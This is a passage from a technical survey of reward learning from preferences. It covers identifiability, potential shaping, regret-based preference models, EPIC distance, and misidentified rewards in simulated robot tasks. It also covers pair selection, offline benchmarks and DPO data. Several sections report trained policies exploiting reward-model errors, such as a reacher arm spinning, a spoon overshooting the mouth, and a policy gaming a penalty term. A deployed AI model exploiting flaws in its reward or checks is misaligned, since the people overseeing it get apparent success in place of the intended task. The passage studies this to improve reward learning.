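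In general, the visit counts form a matrix M, with one row per trajectory and one column per kind of state. If r is the list of rewards and g the list of returns, fitting the labels exactly means M·r = g. If M·v = 0 for some list v, then r + v fits just as well. In the example, v = (1, −1, 0), which moves reward from the coin to the door without changing any recorded return. The number of linearly independent choices of v is the number of columns minus the rank of M. The rank is the number of rows left after removing, one at a time, any row that is a linear combination of the rest. The trajectory that visits both once is the average of the other two, so the three rows have rank 2, leaving one independent v. The fourth trajectory raises the rank to 3, so no nonzero v remains.

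Ten thousand more trajectories with equal door and coin counts would leave the rank at 2. Comparisons determine even less than returns, because they depend only on the differences between rows. The differences among the original three rows are all multiples of (1, 1, −2), so comparisons among them can determine at most one combination of the three rewards, no matter how many are collected.

The labels don't determine how the reward is split between the door and the coin. This doesn't matter for a policy that always visits both equally often, because every reward that fits the labels predicts its return correctly. But training searches for the policy with the highest predicted return, so if the fitted reward happens to favour the door, training will find the policy that stays there.

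Two features rarely match exactly in real data, but they might differ in only one trajectory out of a hundred. The feature matrix then has full rank, but the label on that one trajectory determines how the fit divides the reward between the two features. If someone records the return of the door-only trajectory as 1 instead of 0, the fit gives the door and the coin a weight of 1 each. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) points out that several rewards can often fit equally well even with infinite data, and characterizes this ambiguity for demonstrations and trajectory comparisons.

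### Differences that don't affect the policy

Part of this ambiguity is harmless, such as the overall scale of the rewards or, if every trajectory has the same length, a constant per step. Another harmless change is potential shaping, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described in 1999. It gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and changes the reward for moving from s to s′ into

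R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

For example, the potential might rise as the robot gets closer to the table. With γ = 1, the robot then gains a little reward for each step towards the table and loses the same amount for each step away. The potentials in the middle of a trajectory cancel, leaving only those of the first and last states. In a discounted task without an end, the last state's term shrinks to zero, and the policy doesn't control the starting state, so the best policies stay the same. Moving reward from the coin to the door is different because the robot can stay at the door and collect the extra reward at every step.

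Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) note in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* that for any term other than potential shaping, there is some reward and some environment where adding the term changes the best policies. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that combining shaping with positive scaling corresponds exactly to rescaling and shifting the returns.

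For expert demonstrations, *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a similar result, assuming that experts act slightly randomly. The demonstrations identify the reward up to shaping and changes in states that the optimal policy never reaches. The proof assumes that the starting states and environment are fixed. If someone moves the table, the policy may have to pass through those unreached states, where a wrong reward can then affect its behavior.

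### When judges don't add up rewards

So far the labels have followed the returns. Human judges may have something else in mind, especially when they compare short segments. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people respond to regret, meaning how far a segment falls short of the best possible decisions. If the environment has no randomness, the regret of a segment is

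regret = V*(first state) − [sum of rewards in the segment + V*(last state)]

where V*(s) is the highest return obtainable from state s onwards. Suppose each step costs 1 point until the robot reaches a goal five steps away, so V* = −5. After two steps towards the goal, V* is −3, and the regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. After two steps in the wrong direction, V* is −7, and the regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. Both segments have a summed reward of −2, so the usual Bradley–Terry model predicts a coin toss between them. Most people would probably prefer the segment that heads for the goal.

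To test this, Knox and colleagues taught people the rules of a delivery game on a 10 × 10 grid and collected 1,812 preferences from 50 participants. The average loss on held-out preferences was 0.57 for the regret model, 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for guessing. These losses mean that the choices people made had geometric mean probabilities of about 57%, 54% and 50%, so the regret model predicts better, but neither model predicts individual choices well. Both models always led to near-optimal policies with about 180 preferences or more, but the regret model did so more often with roughly 20 to 90.

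Regret also has a theoretical advantage. Knox and colleagues prove that if the preferences follow regret and the dataset contains every possible pair of segments infinitely often, any reward that minimises the loss has the same optimal policies as the true reward. This is because optimal segments have zero regret and all others have more, so the preferences identify the optimal action in every state.

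Summed reward has no such guarantee. Suppose a safe action always earns 0, while a risky one earns either −10 or a prize, with equal chances. A judge who always picks the higher sum ranks the prize first, the safe outcome second and the loss last, whether the prize is 9 or 11. But the risky action is worth taking only if the prize exceeds 10. Noisy judgments can help because how often one outcome is preferred to another depends on how much their rewards differ. Noise doesn't help identify a constant added to the reward at every step, because the constant cancels when segments of equal length are compared.

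The regret model also has drawbacks, since it requires judges who recognise good decisions and an estimate of V* for each candidate reward. The two models are equivalent when the environment has no randomness and both trajectories start in the same state and run to the end. The choice between them therefore matters more for labels on segments than for labels on whole trajectories.

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, instead trained people to judge the way the algorithm assumes. They taught ten people to add up rewards and ten others to calculate regret. Each group's preferences matched its model significantly better than those of a control group of ten people without this training (p < 0.01). The regret group's preferences also led to near-optimal policies more often. The summed-reward group's preferences led to worse policies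 than the control group's, although they matched the assumed model better. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute the worse policies to the identifiability problems of summed reward.

Rewording the question takes less effort. When the researchers replaced "Which path do you prefer?" with "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", preferences moved slightly towards summed reward (p < 0.05, nine people per group), and near-optimal policies became more frequent. A question about good decision-making had no significant effect on the preferences. The researchers judged the improvement in policies from plotted curves, without a significance test, and all the tasks were small grids whose rules the participants had learned.

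### How a small average error becomes a large loss

Even with labels that determine the reward, a finite dataset leaves some error in the model. Let ε be the average error of the predicted reward over the recorded transitions (a transition is one step from a state to the next). The regret of a policy is the difference between the best achievable true return and the policy's own. In a task of T steps,

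regret ≤ 2·K·T·ε

where K measures coverage. At every step, neither the best policy nor the trained one may make any transition more than K times as often as the recordings contain it.

The proof of the bound assumes that policy training maximises the predicted return. Prediction errors along a policy's path add up to at most K·T·ε on average, so the predicted returns of the trained policy and the best policy are each off by at most that much. The trained policy has the highest predicted return, so its true return is at most 2K·T·ε below the best policy's.

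Suppose one recorded second in 10,000 shows the robot holding the cup over the sink. The model gives this state a reward of 5 when the true value is 0 and is right everywhere else, so its average error is 0.0005. A policy that stands at the sink for 20 seconds has a predicted return of 100 and a true return of 0, while a clean delivery has a true return of 10. Here K is 10,000, and the bound guarantees a regret of less than 1 only if the average error is below 1/400,000.

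If a dataset includes every possible transition, K is finite, and a small enough error guarantees low regret. But no level of error is small enough for every dataset, because a reward with average error ε can be off by 5 in a state that makes up a share ε/5 of the recordings, and a policy can spend all its time in that state. Accuracy on held-out comparisons is an even weaker check than average error because it only measures whether the reward ranks each pair correctly.

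### Relearning tests and EPIC distance

To check for such errors with a relearning test, the experimenter freezes the reward model, trains a new policy on it from scratch, and scores that policy by the true reward. Starting from scratch matters when a method trains its reward and policy together. Gleave and colleagues tested two versions of one such method, AIRL, on a maze where a point has to get around a wall. The policies trained alongside the rewards scored −5.4 and −5.1, about as well as a policy trained on the true reward (−5.2). New policies trained on the finished rewards scored −27.3 and −30.7.

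A relearning test takes a lot of computation, and a policy may score poorly only because the reinforcement learning algorithm failed. A good score can also be misleading. In an example from Gleave and colleagues, the user prefers A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks A first and C above B. The policy goes to A and passes the test. If A later becomes unreachable, the policy goes to C, the worst of the three.

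EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which Gleave and colleagues introduced, compares a learned reward with the true one without training a policy. It first removes potential shaping:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γ·R(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γ·R(S, A, S′)]

The capital letters stand for randomly drawn states and actions, and E is the average over them. If shaping raises the reward for a transition, it changes the averages by the opposite amount, so C(R) stays the same. EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen set of transitions, and the distance is √((1 − ρ)/2). The distance is 0 for rewards that differ only by shaping, scale or a constant, and 1 for opposite rewards. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) explains that this makes EPIC a pseudometric, which, unlike an ordinary distance, can be zero between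 two different functions.

The EPIC distance depends on the transitions chosen for the comparison. The table shows distances from the true reward in the maze, using transitions from a random policy, an expert policy and a mixture of both. The last column gives the relearning score.

| Reward function | Random | Expert | Mixture | True return of a new policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −5.2 |
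| Regression on rewards | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.03 | −5.5 |
| Trajectory preferences | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.06 | −5.6 |
| AIRL, states only | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.40 | −27.3 |
| AIRL, states and actions | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.89 | −30.7 |
| Mirage | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.40 | −30.4 |

For the four learned rewards, a small distance from the true reward goes with a good policy. Gleave and colleagues designed another reward, Mirage, to have a small distance but train a bad policy. Mirage matches the true reward except near one remote spot, where it gives more reward than at the goal. The random policy rarely gets around the wall, and the expert goes straight to the goal, so neither provides enough data from that spot. A mixture of the two policies does, because the expert's actions take the point around the wall and the random actions make it wander.

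The EPIC regret bound depends on coverage, through K, in the same way as the simpler bound above. With discount factor γ, the regret is at most 16·K·‖R‖·D/(1 − γ), where D is the EPIC distance and ‖R‖ is the size of the rewards. EPIC is hard to use outside simulation because it needs the true reward or a good substitute. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) adds that the averages in C(R) include transitions from outside the training data, where a learned reward may be inaccurate. *STARC* (2023) proves that no metric of EPIC's type is "sound" in its formal sense. One sign of this weakness is the factor ‖R‖, which can make the bound too loose to be useful when the rewards are large but the policies differ little in return.

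### High accuracy and bad policies in three robot tasks

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) tests how far held-out accuracy can be trusted. It defines reward misidentification as what happens when a learned reward has low test error but a policy that optimises it performs poorly under the true reward. The simulated tasks were Reacher, where an arm moves its tip to a target; Feeding, where a robot brings food to a person's mouth with a spoon; and Itch Scratching, where a robot scratches a spot on a person's arm.

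Tien and colleagues created trajectories of mixed quality by replacing between 0% and 100% of an expert policy's actions with random ones. They compared all pairs of 324 trajectories and used the true reward to label the resulting 52,326 preferences. The reward network had two hidden layers and was trained with weight decay and early stopping, two common guards against overfitting. The test set contained 1,770 pairs from 60 separate trajectories. The table compares policies trained on the learned reward with policies trained on the true one, averaged over three runs.

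| | Reacher | Feeding | Itch Scratching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy | 96.6% | 97.6% | 92.8% |
| Success, learned reward | 10% | 60% | 1% |
| Success, true reward | 83% | 99% | 97% |
| True return, learned reward | −42.7 | −27.4 | −47.2 |
| True return, true reward | −5.6 | 128.9 | 248.4 |

The unsuccessful policies did find behaviour that the reward model scores highly, so policy training didn't cause the failures. On Reacher, the unsuccessful policy gets a return of 45.0 under the learned reward, while the policy trained on the true reward gets only 3.4. The same pattern holds on the other two tasks.

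In Reacher, the arm folds up and spins. The reward model correctly ranks a folded arm below one that reaches the target, but it rewards a folded arm that spins fast far more than either. In Feeding, nearly all the recorded attempts approach the mouth from the front. The model learned to reward a decrease in the signed difference between spoon and mouth rather than in the distance, so the spoon moves past the mouth and behind the person's head. In Itch Scratching, the robot turns the last section of its arm in circles near the itch.

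More preference data didn't reliably help. On Reacher, going from 780 to 52,326 preferences raised test accuracy from 93.9% to 96.6%, but the true return fell from −13.3 to −42.7. On Feeding, the same increase raised success from 6% to 60%. On the simulated runner HalfCheetah, the learned reward was misidentified with 780 preferences but roughly right with 7,140 or more. Tien and colleagues attribute this to HalfCheetah's true reward depending mainly on forward speed, which the network receives directly.

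### What makes misidentification worse

A reward model can learn to reward distractor features, which are inputs that aren't part of the true reward. Reacher's true reward depends only on the distance to the target and the force of the action, but the model also receives joint angles, angular velocities and the target's coordinates. In the training data, high speed correlates with slightly higher reward, so the model gives speed a small positive weight. This has a negligible effect on the predicted reward at recorded speeds but a very large one when the arm spins. Removing the distractors greatly improved the policy. Removing them didn't help in Feeding, because the signed difference between spoon and mouth is part of the true reward there.

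**Noisy preferences.** Tien and colleagues simulated judges who chose according to Bradley–Terry probabilities, discounted earlier rewards, skipped pairs of poor trajectories, or gave the wrong answer 10% of the time. Policy performance dropped sharply while the reward models' test accuracy stayed high. The Bradley–Terry judge mislabelled fewer than 3% of pairs. In these tests, some reward models with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse policies than models with 98.5%. Adding more noisy preferences seemed to do further harm, even though the share of wrong labels stayed about the same.

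**Hidden features.** When the reward model for Feeding couldn't observe the food, the robot brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food, and it succeeded only 4% of the time. When the reward model could observe all the features, the robot succeeded 97% of the time, compared with 60% in the main experiment, apparently because the network was larger. A policy that also couldn't observe the food but was trained on the true reward still succeeded 99% of the time, so the missing information was important for learning the reward but hardly affected the robot's ability to carry out the task.

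**Model capacity.** Larger reward networks steadily improved the policy only on Feeding with the full dataset. On Reacher, the policy improved at first, then became worse than the one trained with the smallest network.

Complicated rewards can be hard to learn. In a scratching task, a scratch counts only if the tool touches the right area, has moved since the last contact and doesn't press too hard. The network had all the necessary measurements but never learned to combine them. More data, a larger network and removing distractors didn't solve the problem, but adding one input that marks a successful scratch greatly improved performance.

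EPIC distances show why some of these problems are hard to see in the training data. The table gives the distance from the true reward on the transitions used to train the reward model and on those that arose during policy training. Each pair of rows is one comparison.

| Reward model | Reward-training data | Policy-training data |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 0.165 | 0.130 |
| Noisy labels | 0.136 | 0.164 |
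| Smaller network | 0.233 | 0.598 |
| Larger network | 0.210 | 0.707 |
| All features visible | 0.165 | 0.309 |
| Food hidden | 0.684 | 0.699 |

Noisy labels and a larger network both bring the reward model closer to the true reward on its training data but move it further away in the states the policy visits. With hidden features, the distance is already large on the training data, so a test there would catch the problem.

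### Keeping the policy near the data

The trouble lies outside the reward model's training data, but performance got worse when Tien and colleagues penalised the policy for going there. They trained a second network to distinguish that data from the transitions that arise during policy training, used its output to estimate how far the policy had strayed, and subtracted a multiple of this estimate from the reward. None of the four penalty strengths they tried helped. They suggest that the policy exploited errors in the penalty just as it had in the reward. The second network didn't change during policy training, so we can't tell from this result whether an updated one would work.

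Tien and colleagues also tried collecting new labels during policy training, as Christiano and colleagues did in 2017. In each of 50 rounds, they took ten trajectories from the latest policy, compared them with each other and with the old data, and continued training both the reward model and the policy. The reward model's test error was very low, but the policy still performed poorly. They call this a preliminary exploration, but it suggests that new labels from the current policy don't automatically close the coverage gap.

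### Choosing trajectories that separate the explanations

In the door-and-coin example, a single trajectory that visited one without the other solved the problem. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) presents a method that searches the recorded data for such trajectories. The paper uses "reward confusion" to mean that a reward model relies on a feature that merely accompanies the real one in the data.

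Six small grid tasks were each built with a misleading cue. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when the agent moves and becomes still when it stops. Trajectories that go straight to the goal end with still water, so a reward model can learn to reward still water instead of reaching the goal. A policy trained on this reward can then score well by stopping anywhere. In the other three tasks, the goal has its usual position or colour in 90% of the training environments, but this pattern does not hold in the test environments.

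The IMPEC method uses a reward network with a probability distribution over its weights, which shows where the labels leave the reward uncertain. At each step, it picks the trajectory whose place in the ranking would reduce this uncertainty most. It finds that place by comparing the trajectory with a few that are already ranked, then infers the remaining preferences from the order, so the judge has fewer comparisons to make. The table shows average true returns and standard deviations over five runs, with the same number of comparisons for both methods.

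| Task | Misleading cue | Standard method | IMPEC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty room | Still water | 12.9 ± 8.2 | 18.1 ± 2.2 |
| Moving obstacles | Still water | 7.2 ± 6.6 | 11.8 ± 2.8 |
| Lava | Still water | 8.7 ± 12.8 | 17.7 ± 2.0 |
| Lava, goal moved | Usual position | 3.5 ± 1.3 | 7.2 ± 2.2 |
| Fetch a key | Usual colour | 10.6 ± 2.9 | 11.5 ± 1.2 |
| Go to a door | Usual wall | 1.6 ± 0.3 | 1.7 ± 0.5 |

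The standard method's results vary widely because some runs learned the right goal and others learned a completely wrong one. IMPEC had fewer complete failures, but it showed little or no gain on the last two tasks, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that five runs per task provide weak statistical support. Two other methods that choose informative pairs without building a full ranking often did no better than the standard one.

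IMPEC can select only from recorded trajectories. If every trajectory in the dataset ends at the goal with still water, no choice of comparisons will separate reaching the goal from keeping the water still. The experiments also used fairly reliable judges. A wrong answer could do more damage with IMPEC than in ordinary preference learning, because the method infers many other preferences from the position it assigns to each trajectory.

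## How does the spread of returns in the dataset change the learned reward?

Comparing two trajectories gives information only about how they differ, so the range of outcomes in a dataset limits what comparisons can reveal. If every recorded carry of the cup is about equally good, every pair is a near-tie. If half the carries are flawless and the rest end with the cup on the floor, every pair either is a near-tie or has an obvious winner. The Bradley–Terry model gives a way to calculate how much information each kind of pair provides.

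### How much one comparison reveals

Suppose the reward has a single unknown weight w, and two trajectories differ by x in the feature that w multiplies. The difference in returns is d = w·x, and the judge picks the better trajectory with probability p = σ(w·x). Fisher information is a standard measure of how precisely data determine an unknown number. For one such label it is

I(w) = x² · p(1 − p)

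The factor p(1 − p) is the variance of the label, which is largest at p = 1/2 and close to zero when p is near 0 or 1. The factor x² appears because a small change in w changes d by x times as much. The table gives the values for w = 1. Its last column takes the standard error of an estimate from n labels to be roughly 1/√(n·I).

| Gap x | Chance that the better one wins | Information per pair | Pairs needed for a standard error of 0.1 |
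|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.06 | 1,700 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 | 510 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.42 | 240 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.17 | 600 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.005 | 22,000 |

A comparison between two trajectories gives the most information about the reward's scale, w, when their returns differ by about 2.4, where the better trajectory wins 92% of the time. Much smaller or larger gaps give little information. Doubling w raises the win rate from 88% to 98% at a gap of 2, but only from 62% to 73% at a gap of 0.5. At a gap of 5, doubling w raises the win rate from 99.3% to 99.995%, a change that takes hundreds of labels to detect.

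These gaps are measured in units of the judge's noise, so a careful judge may easily tell apart two carries that a careless judge can barely distinguish.

*Attention Limited Reward Learning* finds that a label is most informative about the difference d between two particular trajectories near a 50–50 split. The apparent contradiction arises because information about d depends only on p(1 − p), without the factor x². A near-tie therefore helps measure how close two trajectories are but is poor for estimating a weight that applies to all trajectories. The paper models inattentive judges by multiplying d by an attention factor β, which multiplies the information at an even split by β². A judge who is half as attentive therefore has to label four times as many pairs to provide the same information.

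### Labels without noise

In many simulations, including those of Tien and colleagues, the trajectory with the higher true return is always labeled as preferred. Each label then gives only the sign of the gap d. If the reward has a single positive weight, changing its value doesn't change the label for any pair, so no gap helps estimate the reward's scale.

When the reward has two weights, noiseless labels can reveal their ratio, and comparisons between trajectories with nearly equal returns narrow it most. In the cup example, delivery adds 10 to the return, each second of spilling subtracts 1, and leaving the cup on the counter gives 0. Suppose the judge prefers a delivery with nine seconds of spilling to leaving the cup, but prefers leaving the cup to a delivery with eleven seconds of spilling. Those two answers place the ratio between 9 and 11. Comparing a flawless delivery with a dropped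 cup would not narrow it any further.

A Bradley–Terry judge would get each of these two comparisons wrong 27% of the time, because the returns differ by only 1. Getting the same bracket would take many repeated votes. A dataset with many close comparisons is therefore more useful with an accurate judge than with a noisy one, and a result from noiseless simulated labels may not hold for human labels.

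### Choosing pairs with several weights

For a reward with many weights, x becomes a list of feature differences, and the information from each pair becomes a matrix, p(1 − p)·x·xᵀ. These matrices are summed over pairs. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, select the pairs that make the determinant of this sum largest, a rule called D-optimality in classical experimental design. The determinant is zero whenever the pairs leave some combination of weights undetermined, as happened when the robot always visited the door and the coin equally often. The rule therefore favours pairs whose feature differences point in many directions and are moderate in size. Shen and colleagues compare an uninformative pair to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, where the result is predictable.

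One study tested eight rules for selecting pairs to train reward models for text. Three language models generated the responses, and an existing reward model judged them. One rule picked the pairs closest to an even split, and another picked those with the largest predicted difference. D-optimality and a variant that takes earlier labels into account did better than the rest. The reward models trained with these two rules ordered test responses more accurately, picked better responses out of 500, and varied less between runs.

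One of the competing rules maximised the same determinant without the factor p(1 − p), so it selected for variety regardless of the size of the gap. Its weaker results suggest that moderate gaps help in addition to variety. Allowing comparisons between responses to different prompts made labelling more efficient for all the rules, especially the one that picks near-ties. However, the study didn't train policies on the learned rewards. It picked the best of 500 responses, which puts less optimisation pressure on a reward model than reinforcement learning does.

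### Coverage of good behaviour

Varied returns make comparisons informative, but the learned reward must also be accurate in the states the trained policy visits. The regret bound in the previous section required the data to cover both the best policy and the trained one. *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2024) requires coverage only of the best policy, because its method is pessimistic. The method keeps every reward function and every model of the environment that fits the data well enough, then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case return across them. A policy that visits states with little data has a low worst-case return, so the method tends to avoid it.

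Their measure of coverage, the concentrability coefficient, is the largest ratio, across candidate models, of a model's error along the best policy's path to its error on the recorded data. For models of the environment, it is at most the largest ratio between how often the best policy takes an action in some state and how often the recordings contain it. If the best policy spends a tenth of its time on something that makes up a thousandth of the recordings, this bound is at least 100. For rewards, the coefficient can be much larger, because a preference depends on a whole trajectory and whole trajectories rarely match.

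The part of their bound that comes from errors in the reward is proportional to

C · κ / √N

where C is the coverage coefficient for rewards, N is the number of preferences, and κ is the largest value of 1/[p(1 − p)] for any difference in returns that the candidate rewards allow. If returns can differ by at most 2, κ is 9.5. If they can differ by 5, κ is 150, and it takes about 250 times as many preferences to get the same guarantee. This is a worst-case figure, and nobody would need that many in practice. It reflects the same flat tail of the logistic curve that makes extreme contrasts uninformative.

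Pace and colleagues also varied the quality of the recorded behaviour in a small artificial problem and counted the preferences needed to come within 20 points of the best policy on a 100-point scale. Data from a nearly optimal policy required the fewest, and the number rose as the behaviour became worse. Fully optimal data was the exception, because its lack of variety made it hard to learn a reward from preferences. Experiments on HalfCheetah also favoured better data. On this evidence, a useful spread includes good behaviour and some departures from it.

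The judge can compare simulated trajectories instead of recorded ones. Pace and colleagues' method, Sim-OPRL, learns a model of the environment from the recordings, simulates policies that might be optimal, and asks the judge to compare the simulations. On HalfCheetah with recordings from a random policy, Sim-OPRL needed about 50 preferences to reach the target, compared with 71 for the most uncertain recorded pairs and 108 for random recorded pairs. On a simulation of sepsis treatment, it needed 225, compared with 642 for the most uncertain recorded pairs. The method depends on an accurate model of the environment, and the number of preferences needed rose steeply when there were few recordings.

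### A dataset that fills up with good behaviour

When a method collects comparisons while the policy trains, its data can lose their spread of returns by accident. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, studied this with a method close to that of Christiano and colleagues. A policy they call the sampler trains on the current reward model, and its behaviour supplies the segments for the next round of comparisons.

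On HalfCheetah, every run collected 2,000 comparisons of 50-step segments, spread evenly over 50 rounds, from a simulated judge with Bradley–Terry noise. The experimenters varied only the sampler's total training, from 1 million to 8 million steps, or 20,000 to 160,000 steps between rounds. For each setting, they learned ten reward models and ran five relearning tests on each, with a new policy every time.

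When the sampler trained for longer, it performed better, but new policies trained on the final reward model performed worse. In an example dataset from the 8-million-step setting, most segments had high true returns, while one from the 1-million-step setting covered the range more evenly. McKinney and colleagues hypothesise that the reward model overfits the high-return region when its dataset contains few segments from the transition between poor and good running. The sampler went through that transition early in training, guided by reward models fitted to its behaviour at the time, whereas a new policy starts from random movements and has only the final reward model to guide it.

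The 2,000 comparisons are more than the number from which Tien and colleagues learned a misidentified reward on HalfCheetah, and fewer than the number from which they learned a roughly correct one. The mix of data may matter most in this intermediate range, although the two experiments also differ in other ways.

The experiment doesn't isolate the spread of returns. Training the sampler for longer also raises the average return, changes which states it visits, and makes the segments more alike. It also changes the gaps in return between segments, and therefore how noisy the labels are. Any of these changes could have harmed the new policies. A cleaner test would draw several datasets from one pool of trajectories, keep the average return the same and the variety of states similar, and vary only the spread.

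The effect also did not appear in a 10 × 10 grid where the agent earns 10 points for reaching a corner. There the new policies did slightly better than their samplers, and their performance levelled off with more sampler training instead of falling. The EPIC distance between the learned and true rewards still began to grow after 400,000 steps. A reward can evidently get worse by this measure without changing the best route to a corner. McKinney and colleagues suggest that partial damage is unlikely in such a small problem because the sampler either finds the best policy or fails to explore. In another grid, replacing a single reward network with an ensemble had a large effect on the new policies.

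### Benchmarks where the reward hardly matters

A narrow dataset can also make it hard for testers to notice a bad reward. In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) replaced every reward in standard offline reinforcement learning datasets with either the dataset's average reward or zero. The table shows some of their results, averaged over three runs. "Expert", "medium" and "random" describe the policy that produced the recordings, and the last column gives the score of a policy that acts at random.

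| Dataset | True reward | Constant reward | Zero reward | Random policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, expert | 572 | 617 | 428 | 18 |
| HalfCheetah, expert | 468 | 511 | 493 | −286 |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 4,096 | 3,984 | 3,898 | −286 |
| Hopper, random | 123 | 130 | 29 | 18 |
| HalfCheetah, random | 11 | −49 | −48 | −286 |
| Highway merging, random | 160 | 85 | 86 | 117 |
| Small maze | 104 | 57 | 55 | 50 |
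| Medium maze | 135 | 31 | 35 | 45 |

The constant reward cost nothing on the expert data, but on the medium maze it cost more than three quarters of the score. The policies came from advantage-weighted regression, an algorithm that imitates the recorded actions and gives each one the weight

exp[(return that followed − expected return) / β]

where β controls how sharply the weights differ. If all rewards are zero, both returns are zero and every action gets a weight of 1. The algorithm then simply copies the recordings, and copying works well when they come from a competent robot. The maze recordings show a ball rolling to randomly chosen places, so a copy of them has no particular destination.

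A positive constant reward is still informative in Hopper because episodes end when the robot falls over. Longer trajectories get higher returns, which favours the actions that kept the robot upright. This probably explains why the constant reward did as well as the true reward on Hopper's random data, while the zero reward did not. The zero reward also lost a quarter of the score on Hopper's expert data.

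The expert rows are also weaker evidence than they look, because they compare policies that were all fairly poor. Even with the true reward, the algorithm scored far lower on HalfCheetah's expert data than on its medium data. Sestini and colleagues' offline experiments with another algorithm support the general point, since training with a constant reward scored fairly close to training with the true one on Hopper's expert data.

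Datasets on which a trivial reward works about as well as the true one can't be used to rank reward-learning methods. On the medium HalfCheetah data, training with the true reward and training with a constant reward both lead to scores of around 4,000, and on Hopper's expert data the constant reward leads to a higher score. A high score on such datasets shows that the recorded behaviour was good or that the algorithm copies well. Shin and colleagues therefore looked for datasets where trivial rewards and random behaviour all score clearly below the true reward, and used five of them to compare ways of choosing which pairs to label.

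Varied recordings can also be enough to learn behaviour that none of them shows in full. Shin and colleagues recorded 1,000 random trajectories of a cart with a pole hinged to it, each 200 steps long. On average, the pole was upright and the cart in view for 23 of those steps. A policy trained on a reward learned from preferences over this data kept the pole up for 111 steps. When the preferences favoured spinning the pole counter-clockwise, the policy did so for an average of 190 steps, compared with 72 in the recordings. This was possible because the poor trajectories contained scattered moments of good behaviour that the learned reward could identify.

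### How far apart should two answers be?

The same question comes up in training language models, where developers can often choose which two answers to put in a pair. Most experiments on it use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which has no separate reward model, so the results are only indirect evidence about reward models. DPO defines the reward of an answer as β·log(π/π₀), where π is the probability of the answer under the current model and π₀ is its probability under the starting model, and then applies the Bradley–Terry loss.

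Findings conflict on how large the gap between paired answers should be. *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* (2025) compared three sets of 5,000 pairs, in which the scores of the two answers differed by at least 3, exactly 2 or exactly 1. Larger gaps consistently produced better models. A language model assigned the scores, and the paper argues that its occasional mistakes rarely reverse the order of two answers whose scores are far apart. By contrast, *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) selects pairs with small gaps, on the grounds that large ones produce weak gradients. *Instruction Quality Matters* (2026) similarly argues that better rejected answers keep the gradient informative.

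Much of the disagreement comes from using "gap" for both the difference the model in training predicts between two answers and the difference the judge sees. The gradient shrinks when the predicted gap is large, and the risk of a wrong label shrinks when the judge sees a large gap. A pair that the judge sees as far apart but the model still rates as close therefore has a reliable label and a strong gradient. Selecting pairs only for a small predicted gap also brings in true near-ties, whose labels are the least reliable.

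Some public datasets contain wrong labels. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) rescored the pairs in several DPO datasets with an independent reward model and found pairs whose order looked wrong, though some of these may be the reward model's mistakes. The paper proposes keeping pairs with good prompts and a consistent order.

Experiments on gap size also tend to change the quality of the chosen answers, because a developer can widen the gap by choosing a better answer. To separate the two effects, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, built datasets that held either the gap or the quality of the chosen answers roughly fixed. They used an existing reward model to score quality. The last column shows the trained model's score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general conversation that corrects for answer length.

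| What changed | Quality of chosen answers | Gap | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better chosen answers, large gap | −5.15 → −2.98 | 3.45 → 3.54 | 24.3 → 33.0 |
| Better chosen answers, small gap | −6.59 → −3.56 | 1.49 → 1.34 | 21.3 → 28.4 |
| Wider gap, same chosen answers | −2.98 | 1.92 → 3.54 | 31.6 → 33.0 |
| Wider gap, same chosen answers | −3.56 | 1.34 → 4.51 | 28.4 → 29.2 |

Improving the chosen answers added 7.1 to 8.7 points, while widening the quality gap between chosen and rejected answers added only 0.8 to 1.4. Quality also had a larger effect per unit of change, with each unit of quality worth between 2 and 4 points and each unit of gap worth less than 1. On a larger dataset, keeping the best answers as the chosen ones but replacing the worst rejected answers with fairly good ones lowered the score from 36.5 to 33.6. Keeping the worst answers as the rejected ones and improving the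 chosen answers from low quality to the best raised the score from 25.8 to 36.5.

This result probably doesn't transfer to separate reward models. Pan and colleagues show that the policy minimising the DPO loss is proportional to

(p_chosen / p_rejected)^(1/β) × π₀

where p_chosen and p_rejected are the probabilities of the answer among the chosen and the rejected ones. If β = 1 and the rejected answers come from the starting model, π₀ cancels and the trained model reproduces the distribution of the chosen answers. DPO is then a form of imitation, so the quality of what it imitates sets the ceiling. A separate reward model doesn't write answers. Its loss depends only on differences in reward, and two mediocre answers can show perfectly well that a factual error is bad. It does need good answers in its data for another reason, which is that the policy will eventually produce some and the model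 will have to score them.

### Mixing the sources

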